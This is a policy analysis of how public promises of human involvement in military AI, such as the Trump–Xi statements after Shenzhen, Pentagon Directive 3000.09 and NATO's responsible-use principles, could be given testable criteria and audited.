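# How Promises of Human Involvement in Military AI Could Be Made Auditable

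## What promises of human involvement leave undefined

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search drone and satellite imagery, rank possible targets, steer weapons and, in some systems, choose what a weapon hits. Governments, alliances and the companies that supply the software usually say publicly that a person takes part in, controls or decides these uses. Such a statement is a human involvement claim. These claims matter legally because international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, relies on people to apply its rules and to answer for breaking them. They also matter because armed forces keep most details of these systems secret, and outsiders therefore have little else to judge by. But the claims seldom specify who is involved, in which decision or in what way, so nobody outside the armed force can check whether it does what was claimed.

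### What the two governments said after Shenzhen

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that under their agreement "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent also phrased it as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

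Bessent seems to have meant his three wordings as one promise, but they differ a good deal in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover even the choice of a single target or a supply route. "Major military actions" excludes minor ones, and Bessent gave no threshold. The wording about launching an operation is narrower still, because a president launches a war by ordering it, as Trump did against Iran in February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir's software. After a month the count had reached 13,000. Read literally, the wording about launching would let Trump's one order count as the human involvement for all 13,000 targets.

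Bessent's phrase "decisions that SI makes" also implies that the machine decides and the human is somehow involved, which could mean approving the decision, watching it or hearing about it afterwards. He did not say whether the human is a president, a commander, a drone operator or a programmer. Nor did he say what that person must see, how much time they must have, or whether they can refuse. He mentioned no exceptions, although an obvious candidate is a ship under missile attack, which may have only seconds to fire back.

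China's official account is shorter on the subject. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. "Control" is a stronger word than "involved", since a person in control can presumably stop the machine. But Xi applied it to AI as a whole, and a government could claim that sort of control by pointing to licensing rules and data-centre off-switches, far from any battlefield. Xi leaves open the same questions as Bessent about the person, the information, the time, the power to refuse and the exceptions, and he also does not specify which decisions he had in mind.

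No written text from either government records the agreement on military decisions that Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that more than a week after the meeting neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The leaders also expressed different views on AI in general. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

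The two governments have been more exact about other AI commitments. In September 2026, each published a text setting up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. This commitment is modest, but anyone who can learn whether the officials met can check it. Neither quoted passage deals with human involvement in military decisions.

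In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that Trump begin with nuclear weapons by reaffirming a commitment to human control and moving talks on AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts (CNAS, 2026). Few people can order a nuclear strike, so a promise about nuclear weapons can more easily specify which decision it covers and who must make it than a promise about the thousands of smaller decisions in a conventional air campaign. The nuclear promise would still need to state how much that person must know and how long they must have to think.

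### The war in Iran

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that AI helped American forces find and choose targets in Iran. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. The US Department of Defense fought that campaign under a standing policy, Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and so leaves a good deal to whoever decides what is appropriate.

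Those 86 seconds do not measure how long someone spent on each target, because many teams work in parallel in a large campaign and planners may have prepared much of the list before the war began. The public figures do not show how many targets the software proposed, how many people reviewed them or how many they rejected. The pace therefore cannot show that review was careless, but it explains why people who know these systems are worried. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what its makers programmed it to do, while the humans behind it may be unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that militaries currently deploy targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

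Witnesses told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure manual control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A deadly strike on a school in Minab had already cast a shadow over the Pentagon's push for AI targeting (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI can speed up the path to a strike but argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. A promise that "a human is involved" does not cover whether they know this.

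### From detection to strike

Soldiers call the path from detecting a target to hitting it the "kill chain". US doctrine divides it into six stages for targets that turn up during operations. (For planned strikes, staff build and vet a target list in advance, but they face much the same choices.) A person may act at any stage, and does something different at each.

| Stage | What happens | Where a person may act |
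|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors or software detect a possible target | An analyst examines the detection, or sees only those that the software ranks highly |
| Fix | Staff or software establish what it is and where it is | An analyst checks the identification against another source |
| Track | Sensors keep it in view | An operator notices a change, such as civilians arriving |
| Target | Staff choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm and check restrictions | A commander, often with a legal adviser, approves or rejects the strike |
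| Engage | A crew or a weapon uses force | An operator fires, holds fire or, with some weapons, diverts the munition in flight |
| Assess | Staff judge the result | An analyst reports a mistake, or a commander orders another strike |

People also act before the path begins, when they decide what the software will look for. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Palantir's MetaConstellation, a platform that combines data from satellites, radars, social media posts and other sources. Palantir claims that users can write rules that trigger automatic notifications. Whoever writes such a rule influences every notification it triggers, perhaps months later, without seeing any of them.

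"Meaningful human control" has been a central phrase in the international debate on autonomous weapons for years, but Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, describes widely differing interpretations of it. For some supporters of a ban, a human must keep a hand on the trigger. For others, an engineer exercises a degree of control by coding part of the targeting function during development, even if the weapon then makes individual decisions in battle. Both interpretations describe things people really do. But if any human act in a weapon's development or use is enough, every weapon meets the standard, because people built and deployed it.

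The stages also depend on each other. Suppose that software at the "find" stage labels a lorry as a missile launcher, and that the commander at the "target" stage sees the label and a map position but no image. The commander has the authority to reject the strike but no particular reason to. Wood and colleagues list the related worries that the way such software frames options can undermine a person's judgement, and that people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias).

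### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists often describe the human role in terms of a loop, the repeating cycle in which a force observes, decides and acts. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts unless a person stops it. With humans *out of the loop*, the system acts without approval and nobody can intervene.

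The terms are useful shorthand, but each describes a person's relation to one function of a system, and a single strike involves several functions. They also don't specify how much time a person has to act. A supervisor who has three seconds to stop an attack but needs ten to understand what is on the screen is in practice out of the loop, even if formally on it. Holland Michel adds that a user can have every mechanism for intervening and no obligation to use any of them. He writes that control cannot come down to having "a kill-switch that you'll never touch".

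The kind of machine the loop belongs to matters a great deal. An *autonomous weapon system* can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended, once activated, to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A *decision-support system* finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not itself fire. Each target it puts forward for a person to approve or reject is a *nomination*, and each use of force against a target is an *engagement*.

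Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of military AI will not always apply to another, so people should say which system they mean. Promises about military AI should also name the system. With an autonomous weapon, the worry is that nobody chooses the individual target. With decision-support software, somebody has to act on the target nomination before anything happens, unless the output is wired straight to a weapon. A government that promises "a human in the loop" for such software has therefore told the public little more than that the software does not fire. The promise leaves open whether the person thinks about the nomination before acting on it, which is what the witnesses in Congress were worried about.

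Some weapons have an operator in the loop for only part of an attack. Wood and colleagues discuss "last mile targeting", in which a weapon that has only limited autonomy, or that has lost its connection to the operator, completes the attack on its own. For example, an operator might select a vehicle and then lose the radio link to jamming, leaving the onboard software to carry out the strike. The operator was in the loop when choosing the vehicle but could not intervene if a bus then pulled up alongside it. A label such as "in the loop" is therefore of little use unless it specifies which stage of the attack it applies to.

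### The five parts of an audit

An audit needs a claim, a criterion, evidence, an independent examiner and a consequence. In an audit of company accounts, the directors claim that the accounts give a fair picture of the business. Accounting standards are the criterion, and invoices and bank statements are the evidence. An outside firm examines the accounts, and if it refuses to approve them, lenders and regulators can act on the refusal.

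Bessent's statement gives no criterion for whether humans were "involved" in American military decisions. An examiner testing the claim would have to define involvement before deciding which evidence matters. If involvement means a presidential order, one document would be enough. If it means that a person examined every target, the examiner would need a record of each decision and of what the person saw when making it. Opening the Pentagon's files to inspectors would not solve this problem, because without a definition they would not know what to look for.

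Replacing the word "meaningful" does not solve the problem either. Holland Michel proposes "mindful" control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted. He calls this a measurable bar, but it is hard to see how an inspector would measure it as it stands. One of his examples is much closer to a measurable criterion. A weapon's interface might require the user to confirm through other sources that no civilians are near a target before approving an attack. An inspector could find out whether the interface imposes that step and whether the user completed it before a given strike.

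### An invented example

In an invented example, an army uses decision-support software that nominates 240 targets during an eight-hour shift. One officer reviews and approves the nominations. This allows two minutes for each target if the officer takes no breaks and does nothing else. The defence ministry tells the public that "a human approves every strike".

This claim is fairly good compared with other claims of human involvement, because it specifies an act (approval) and covers every strike without exception. The officer is in the loop at the "target" stage. But the ministry has not said who the officer is, what appears on the officer's screen, how long a review takes or what happens to an officer who refuses too often.

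The 120 seconds is also only an average. Suppose 24 nominations look doubtful and the officer spends ten minutes on each. That takes four hours, half the shift, and leaves about 67 seconds for each of the other 216. A less careful officer could approve all 240 from a list in a few minutes, and the ministry's sentence would be equally true in either case.

Two inspectors could reach different conclusions about the ministry's claim from the same files, which hold 240 approvals, each with the officer's name and a time earlier than the strike. One inspector takes "approves" to mean that an authorised person gave the order before the weapon fired, and finds that the ministry told the truth. The other takes it to mean that the officer looked at the evidence and was free to say no. Names and times cannot show that, so she reports that the ministry has not supported its claim. The inspectors could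 also disagree about "strike". If a second missile hits an approved building an hour after the first, when rescuers have gone in, one inspector may count it under the original approval and the other may look for a new one.

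## The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

Inspectors checking an American claim of human involvement would at least have a written policy to start from. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, binds everyone in the department who designs, buys, tests or uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It lists properties that the weapons must have and requires senior review, meaning approval by top Pentagon officials, for some weapons, but it doesn't ban any type of weapon.

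Officials sometimes overstate what the directive promises. In June 2026 a Defense Department official claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop", and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that, once activated, can fire without anyone's permission.

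### From 2012 to the ordered update

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Its definition of an autonomous weapon included the phrase "without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 version replaced "a human operator" with "an operator", but this changes little because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

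Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a working group to support reviews, but no major new limits on weapons, according to another Breaking Defense article. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told the outlet that the additions might sound like more regulation but were probably "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers". Knowing which steps to follow can make it easier for project managers to proceed.

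President Trump ordered a further update on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, and required annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. The memorandum did not require publication, and it called for a classified annex within the same 90 days.

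The memorandum, which also covers contracts with AI suppliers, hints at how the directive might change. In it Trump told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability here means the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. A supervisor who can switch off a drone swarm has that ability even if they chose none of its targets. The order to update the directive does not mention its central phrase, human judgement over the use of force, and so does not require the Pentagon to keep or delete it.

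A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the rewrite and asked for answers by June 26. Gallego (2026) asked, among other things, how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", which the 2023 text may not cover at all.

Whichever version of the directive is in force will soon apply to many more weapons. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command should reach its first operational stage by October 1, 2027. The memo deadlines Vincent lists cover the commander's nomination, career fields for robotics and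 talks with Congress, but not the directive.

### What a weapon must allow

The sentence that officials and critics quote most, in clause 1.2.a, says the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must "allow" commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The glossary explains "operating state" and "state transition matrix" but has no entry for "human judgment" or "appropriate".

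Because the verb in that sentence is "allow", a weapon satisfies the clause if a commander could exercise judgement when using it, whether or not any commander does. A separate clause, 1.2.b, requires people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. That puts a duty on these people as well as on designers, but an inspector would find "appropriate care" as hard to assess as "appropriate levels".

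The sentence also names commanders and operators together without assigning a particular decision to either. A commander who sends a weapon to patrol an area for two hours has exercised some judgement over the use of force, and so has an operator who studies a live picture of one vehicle before firing.

Other parts of clause 1.2.a are easier to test. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. If a commander's written order limited a drone to ten square kilometres and forty minutes, an inspector could compare those limits with the flight data. This check would be impossible if the commander never wrote the limits down.

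The interface requirements (1.2.a.3) are also fairly concrete. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by showing which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must give clear feedback on the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An examiner could put a dozen trained operators in front of the screen and count how many know what the weapon is about to do.

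But these duties are almost entirely about the state of the weapon. None of them expressly requires the screen to show the evidence for calling something a target, the age of that evidence or the software's confidence level. An interface could meet all three duties while labelling a lorry as a missile launcher and showing the commander its map position but no image. A strict reviewer might still object, because the clause's stated purpose is to help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets.

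The directive uses the word "auditable" twice. Clause 1.2.a.2 requires designers to choose suitable technology and data sources that are transparent to "relevant personnel" and that those personnel can audit and explain. The text does not specify who they are, but they are presumably the department's own engineers, testers and investigators. The clause lets them audit the technology and its data, such as the images that engineers used to train a target recogniser, but does not cover an operator's decision to fire.

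"Auditable" appears again in clause 1.2.f, which repeats five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *Traceable* means that relevant personnel understand the technology, its development and its operation, with the help of "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". This principle is mainly about tracing software back to its makers' methods, rather than tracing a strike back to the person who ordered it, as the ordinary meaning of the word might suggest. *Governable* means that the department can detect unintended consequences and can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This safeguard would not help with a system that does what its designers intended while its users approve everything it proposes.

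The "responsible" principle is the most interesting of the five for an auditor. Under it, personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care", so a weapon that merely permits human judgment is not enough; people must exercise it. The directive also instructs the under secretary for research and engineering and the chief digital and AI officer to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles. A testable requirement for this principle would come close to an operational definition of human involvement, one with observable conditions that would lead two inspectors with the same evidence to the same finding.

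### Who selects the target

The directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if the weapon itself selects the target and as semi-autonomous if an operator does. Some autonomous weapons are *operator-supervised*, which means that operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is roughly a human on the loop. The semi-autonomous category, which is roughly a human in the loop, depends on how users intend the weapon to work, and the operator may select either "individual targets or specific target groups".

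A semi-autonomous weapon may do nearly everything except select the target by itself. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition. The category includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. Their crews rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only the selected target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. If the target is a ship and another ship has entered the area by then, the missile may hit the wrong one and still count as semi-autonomous.

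So a great deal depends on the word "selected". The glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets "for engagement", but semi-autonomous software may also identify potential targets. Suppose the software draws a box around a vehicle on a screen and labels it "launcher", and one second later the operator presses a button marked "engage". The Pentagon would presumably say that the operator selected the target, since the vehicle was only a potential target until then. One could also say that the software selected it and the operator consented.

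Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who have also proposed a scheme for recording operators' decisions, have criticised the definition for not specifying what physically counts as selecting a target. The criticism seems right to the extent that the glossary names no observable event. A machine can record a key press made while a particular image is on the screen, but "identification for engagement" could be that key press, a sentence in a commander's order or a thought.

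The difficulty grows when the operator selects a group. The directive's glossary defines a specific target group as a discrete one, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". It explicitly excludes both a general class of targets and a particular model of tank, although Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reads the examples as only a hint that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad. An operator who tells a drone to destroy every T-72 it meets has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense.

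In a harder case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the software has to decide which tanks those are, and that looks very much like selecting targets. The directive has no rule for how long a group remains a group or how far apart its members can move, so two honest inspectors could put the same swarm in different categories.

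The word "intended" causes another problem because it can put identical drones in different categories. The Altius 600 and 700, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. A drone that could arguably work as an autonomous weapon therefore reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous one because of both its design and its operating procedure.

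An inspector who took such a drone apart could not tell which category it belonged to. She would need the mission's software settings, orders and procedures, and proof that nobody changed the settings before take-off. Just Security also describes the dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. Forces in Libya may have used it against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had operated autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its strikes. A trustworthy log of the operators' commands would probably have settled the dispute.

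### How senior review works

An autonomous weapon needs two senior reviews unless an exemption applies. A military service or another part of the department submits the weapon to the under secretary for policy. A working group drawn from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff then supports the reviewers.

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must also approve it before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Clauses 4.1.c and 4.1.d list what they must verify.

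| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise appropriate levels of judgement | Demonstrations have shown that the system, interface, doctrine and training allow them to do so |
| Time and area | The weapon's design keeps engagements within the intended limits, or makes it stop or ask for input | No separate item |
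| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protections are in place, and a monitoring regime covers changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
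| Operators | No separate item | Training is available and in use, and trained operators can readily understand the interface |
| AI principles | Plans exist to ensure consistency with them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

"Formal development" begins at the acquisition milestone known as Milestone B for major programmes and after a preliminary design review for others, so early research and design work can go ahead without review by the three officials. The definition of "fielding" is stricter. It covers any weapon that the department makes available for operational use, even under a prototyping programme, so a service cannot skip the later review by calling the weapon a prototype.

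The requirement on human judgement also becomes stricter between the two reviews. The first requires only that the design include the right capabilities. By the second, before fielding, somebody must have demonstrated them, and the demonstration covers doctrine and training as well as hardware. This is probably the closest the directive comes to an audit of human involvement, since it has a claim, some evidence and a consequence (the weapon stays out of service if any of the three reviewers refuses). But it lacks a stated criterion, because the reviewers decide for themselves which level of judgement is appropriate. They are also senior members of the organisation that wants the weapon. And a demonstration before fielding shows what trained operators can do, which may differ from what they do when tired, weeks into a war.

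Modified weapons need a new review if their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. Engineers may retrain a target recogniser many times during a war, and each new version will behave a little differently. The directive gives no measure of when these small differences add up to a substantial one. The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service asks.

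Outsiders know very little about how the review process has worked. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The public therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that it has not.

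### Exemptions and the waiver

Clause 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with personnel, or platforms with people on board, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, and that select only materiel (roughly, equipment) as targets;
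- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would presumably include some kinds of jamming.

The exemption for bases and crewed platforms covers a ship under missile attack, the obvious exception that Bessent did not mention after Shenzhen. A sailor who had to approve each interception might be killed before approving them all. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels is looser because it does not require the attack to be fast or large. As the Pentagon buys more robotic boats and vehicles, more of the weapons guarding them could enter service without senior review.

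The exemption removes only the need for approval by the three officials. Designers must still allow for appropriate levels of human judgement, the services must still test the weapons, and lawyers must still review them. Commanders in the field also need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that goes beyond its exemption (2.12.c). This safeguard is important for drones like the Altius, because a change of settings or orders might turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. An inspector would need a record of such changes to check compliance.

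Clause 4.2, a single sentence, lets the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The clause does not define urgency or set an expiry date. It does not require the officials to do the review later or to tell anyone outside the department. The waiver covers only the review and its requirements, so the separate duties concerning design, testing and legal review remain in force. Even so, a weapon could reach the battlefield under a waiver without the three officials verifying that its operators can exercise judgement. Wars tend to produce urgent military needs, so the waiver is most likely to be used when outsiders most want to know whether the review took place.

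### The paper trail

The directive does produce documents, and an inspector with access to them could learn a good deal about a weapon.

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption findings (2.2.b) | Why officials decided that a weapon needed no senior review | Whether units later used the weapon in the way the finding describes |
| Test data (Section 3) | How the weapon performed in trials and after changes to its software | How it performed in a particular strike |
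| Legal reviews (2.9.c) | Whether lawyers found the weapon consistent with domestic and international law | Whether a particular attack was lawful |
| Operator certification (2.9.b.7) | That a service trained its operators to exercise judgement | Whether an operator did so on a given day |

The exemption findings matter most for the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, because they record an official's reasoning. The duty to document them is worded a little softly. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the department's guidance requires the finding to be documented. This "should" happen before formal development and again before fielding, though the directive mostly uses "will" or "must" elsewhere.

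All of these records concern a weapon or a group of trained people. No clause expressly requires a decision record, meaning stored evidence of who made a particular decision and when, what they saw, and what they ordered. A few clauses come close. Weapons must give operators feedback on their status, but a display that saves nothing would meet this requirement. After a weapon's first operational tests, the department collects "system data" as its director of operational test and evaluation instructs, and the director also sets standards for collecting data once the weapon is in service. Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers look for a monitoring regime, which must cover changes in "use". The director could probably rely on these provisions to demand a log of every operator's commands, but would also comply by asking only for data such as engine temperatures and software faults.

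Other Pentagon rules may well require units to keep records of their strikes, but nobody can infer from Directive 3000.09 that such records exist. An official who cites the directive as proof of human involvement is citing rules for designing, approving and handling weapons, and those rules do not guarantee any evidence about a particular strike.

The directive also does not require the department to publish reviews, exemption findings or waivers, or even to count them. The Pentagon did publish the directive itself, and one clause gives its public affairs chief a role in guidance on how to talk about autonomous weapons. The silence DefenseScoop met in 2023 was consistent with the directive.

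### Software that only recommends

Clause 1.1.b.7 excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Decision-support software does not fire weapons, so it seems to fall outside the directive. This would exclude the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in Iran.

The directive arguably does cover decision-support software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes functions such as "cuing potential targets to operators", which is much of what this software does. If the software comes as part of a weapon, for example in a drone's control station, the directive seems to cover it. Coverage is doubtful for a separate platform that passes target nominations to many different weapons. The directive does not discuss such platforms, and it leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms.

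*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon is functional and should cover software, but that people still read it as referring to the drone or missile. The paper proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons. CSIS wants the United States to build these systems faster, and it argues that the present reading leaves the software layer where the lethal decision is made outside the rules on assurance and accountability.

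The proposal would have a limited effect on today's targeting software. As long as a person approves each nomination, the software does not select and engage targets without intervention, so it would not be autonomous under the CSIS definition either. The Pentagon could at most classify it as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from senior review. The directive's requirements on design, interfaces, testing and operator training would still apply. Just Security raises a related doubt about what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan and carry out several steps of an operation. It is unclear which of the directive's categories would cover these agents.

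If the hypothetical army with 240 nominations in a shift were American, the directive would have little to do with its reviewing officer. The nominating software would probably be outside the directive's scope. The missiles would count as semi-autonomous because an operator selected every target, so they would need no senior review. The operators who launch them would have training certificates. But the directive would not require anyone to record what the officer saw or how long each review took.

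The glossary also reflects more concern with weapons that malfunction than with people who receive bad advice. It defines an "unintended engagement" as force that hits people or things its users "did not intend to be the targets". NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school early in the war, reportedly because outdated data labelled it as a military facility. Nobody intended to attack a school, but if the commander intended to hit that building, the weapon hit its intended target, and it is debatable whether the directive would treat the strike as unintended. The AI principles partly address such cases because their wording applies to the Pentagon's AI in general and not only to weapons, but they have no senior review attached.

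### The case for flexible wording

The Pentagon left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined on purpose. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates, what the weapon does, how much time there is and how the weapon might fail. Horowitz told NOTUS that he and his colleagues drafted the 2023 text to be adaptable to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told the same outlet that a policy on AI may be out of date six months later.

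This argument is serious because a rule that a person must approve every target would suit a planned air strike but be disastrous for a ship's missile defences. A rule loose enough for the ship would permit far too much in an air strike. Any single number, such as a minimum of thirty seconds per target, would be wrong for most weapons.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that the standard is unclear without a definition. This does not refute the Pentagon's point about context, but a standard that varies between weapons could presumably still be written down for each one. The senior reviewers must verify that operators can exercise an appropriate level of judgement with the particular weapon under review, which they cannot honestly do without some idea of what that level is. For the ship, they might write that an officer switches the defences on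 only after detecting an attack and can switch them off within two seconds. An inspector with the right clearance could test this even if the document stayed classified.

Congress may write the phrase into law without defining it. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as NOTUS described it in June 2026, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not detail what that judgement would look like. The House version defers more to the Pentagon, instructing it to consider many of the same issues when it rewrites the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

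## NATO's principles and British defence policy

NATO also calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in military AI, but it is vaguer than the Pentagon about who must exercise them. The phrase comes from the alliance's first AI strategy, which defence ministers endorsed in October 2021. In it, NATO and its members committed to six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles apply to all AI applications, so they cover both weapons and software that only nominates targets.

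### What the principles require of people

Three of NATO's six principles bear on human involvement. The principle of responsibility and accountability begins with the phrase about judgement and care, without specifying whose. The Pentagon's "responsible" principle is otherwise similar but assigns the duty to "personnel". NATO's principle also requires that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". This establishes who answers for a strike afterwards, but a commander can answer for a strike he never examined. An inspector could check this requirement with little more than an organisation chart.

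Under NATO's principle of explainability and traceability, AI will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks by NATO, the member state or both. The principle does not mention people, so it leaves open whether the operator, the engineer or a military judge has to understand the system. It also lacks the word "auditable", which appears in the Pentagon's equivalent.

Governability calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction". The allies must also be able to spot and prevent effects they did not intend, and to switch off or disconnect a system that shows "unintended behaviour". A weapon with a clear screen and a working off-switch would meet much of this principle. None of the three principles requires a person to approve or even look at a target.

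The NATO allies revised the strategy in July 2024, partly in response to generative AI, but left the principles unchanged. The new text lists "accountability in human-machine teaming" among the issues that need attention. The allies also promised more standards, assessment templates and review processes, along with an alliance-wide system for testing AI. The only outcome the text calls "measurable" is the integration of AI into members' forces, and it sets no comparable goal for how well people supervise AI.

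### The review board and its certification standard

NATO created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to put the principles into practice. Each NATO member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. When the board first met in February 2023, NATO (2023) announced that it would write a certification standard by the end of that year, with "concrete checks and balances", particularly on governability, traceability and reliability.

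The standard seems to be almost three years late. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), written by a NATO adviser on data and AI, still presented standards and toolkits as the board's aims in May 2024 and listed no finished ones. Britain's defence ministry described the standard as under development that November. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a web page updated on November 30, 2026, records the start of the work but not its completion, although it includes events as minor as the launch of a web portal. The board may have finished a version for internal use, but outsiders could not use it to check anybody's claim.

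According to the board's founding text, published by NATO, the finished standard will be a "process standard", which normally means that it certifies the steps a team followed. A team could earn the certificate by assessing the risk that operators approve nominations too readily and writing a plan to reduce it, even if operators then approved just as many bad nominations as before.

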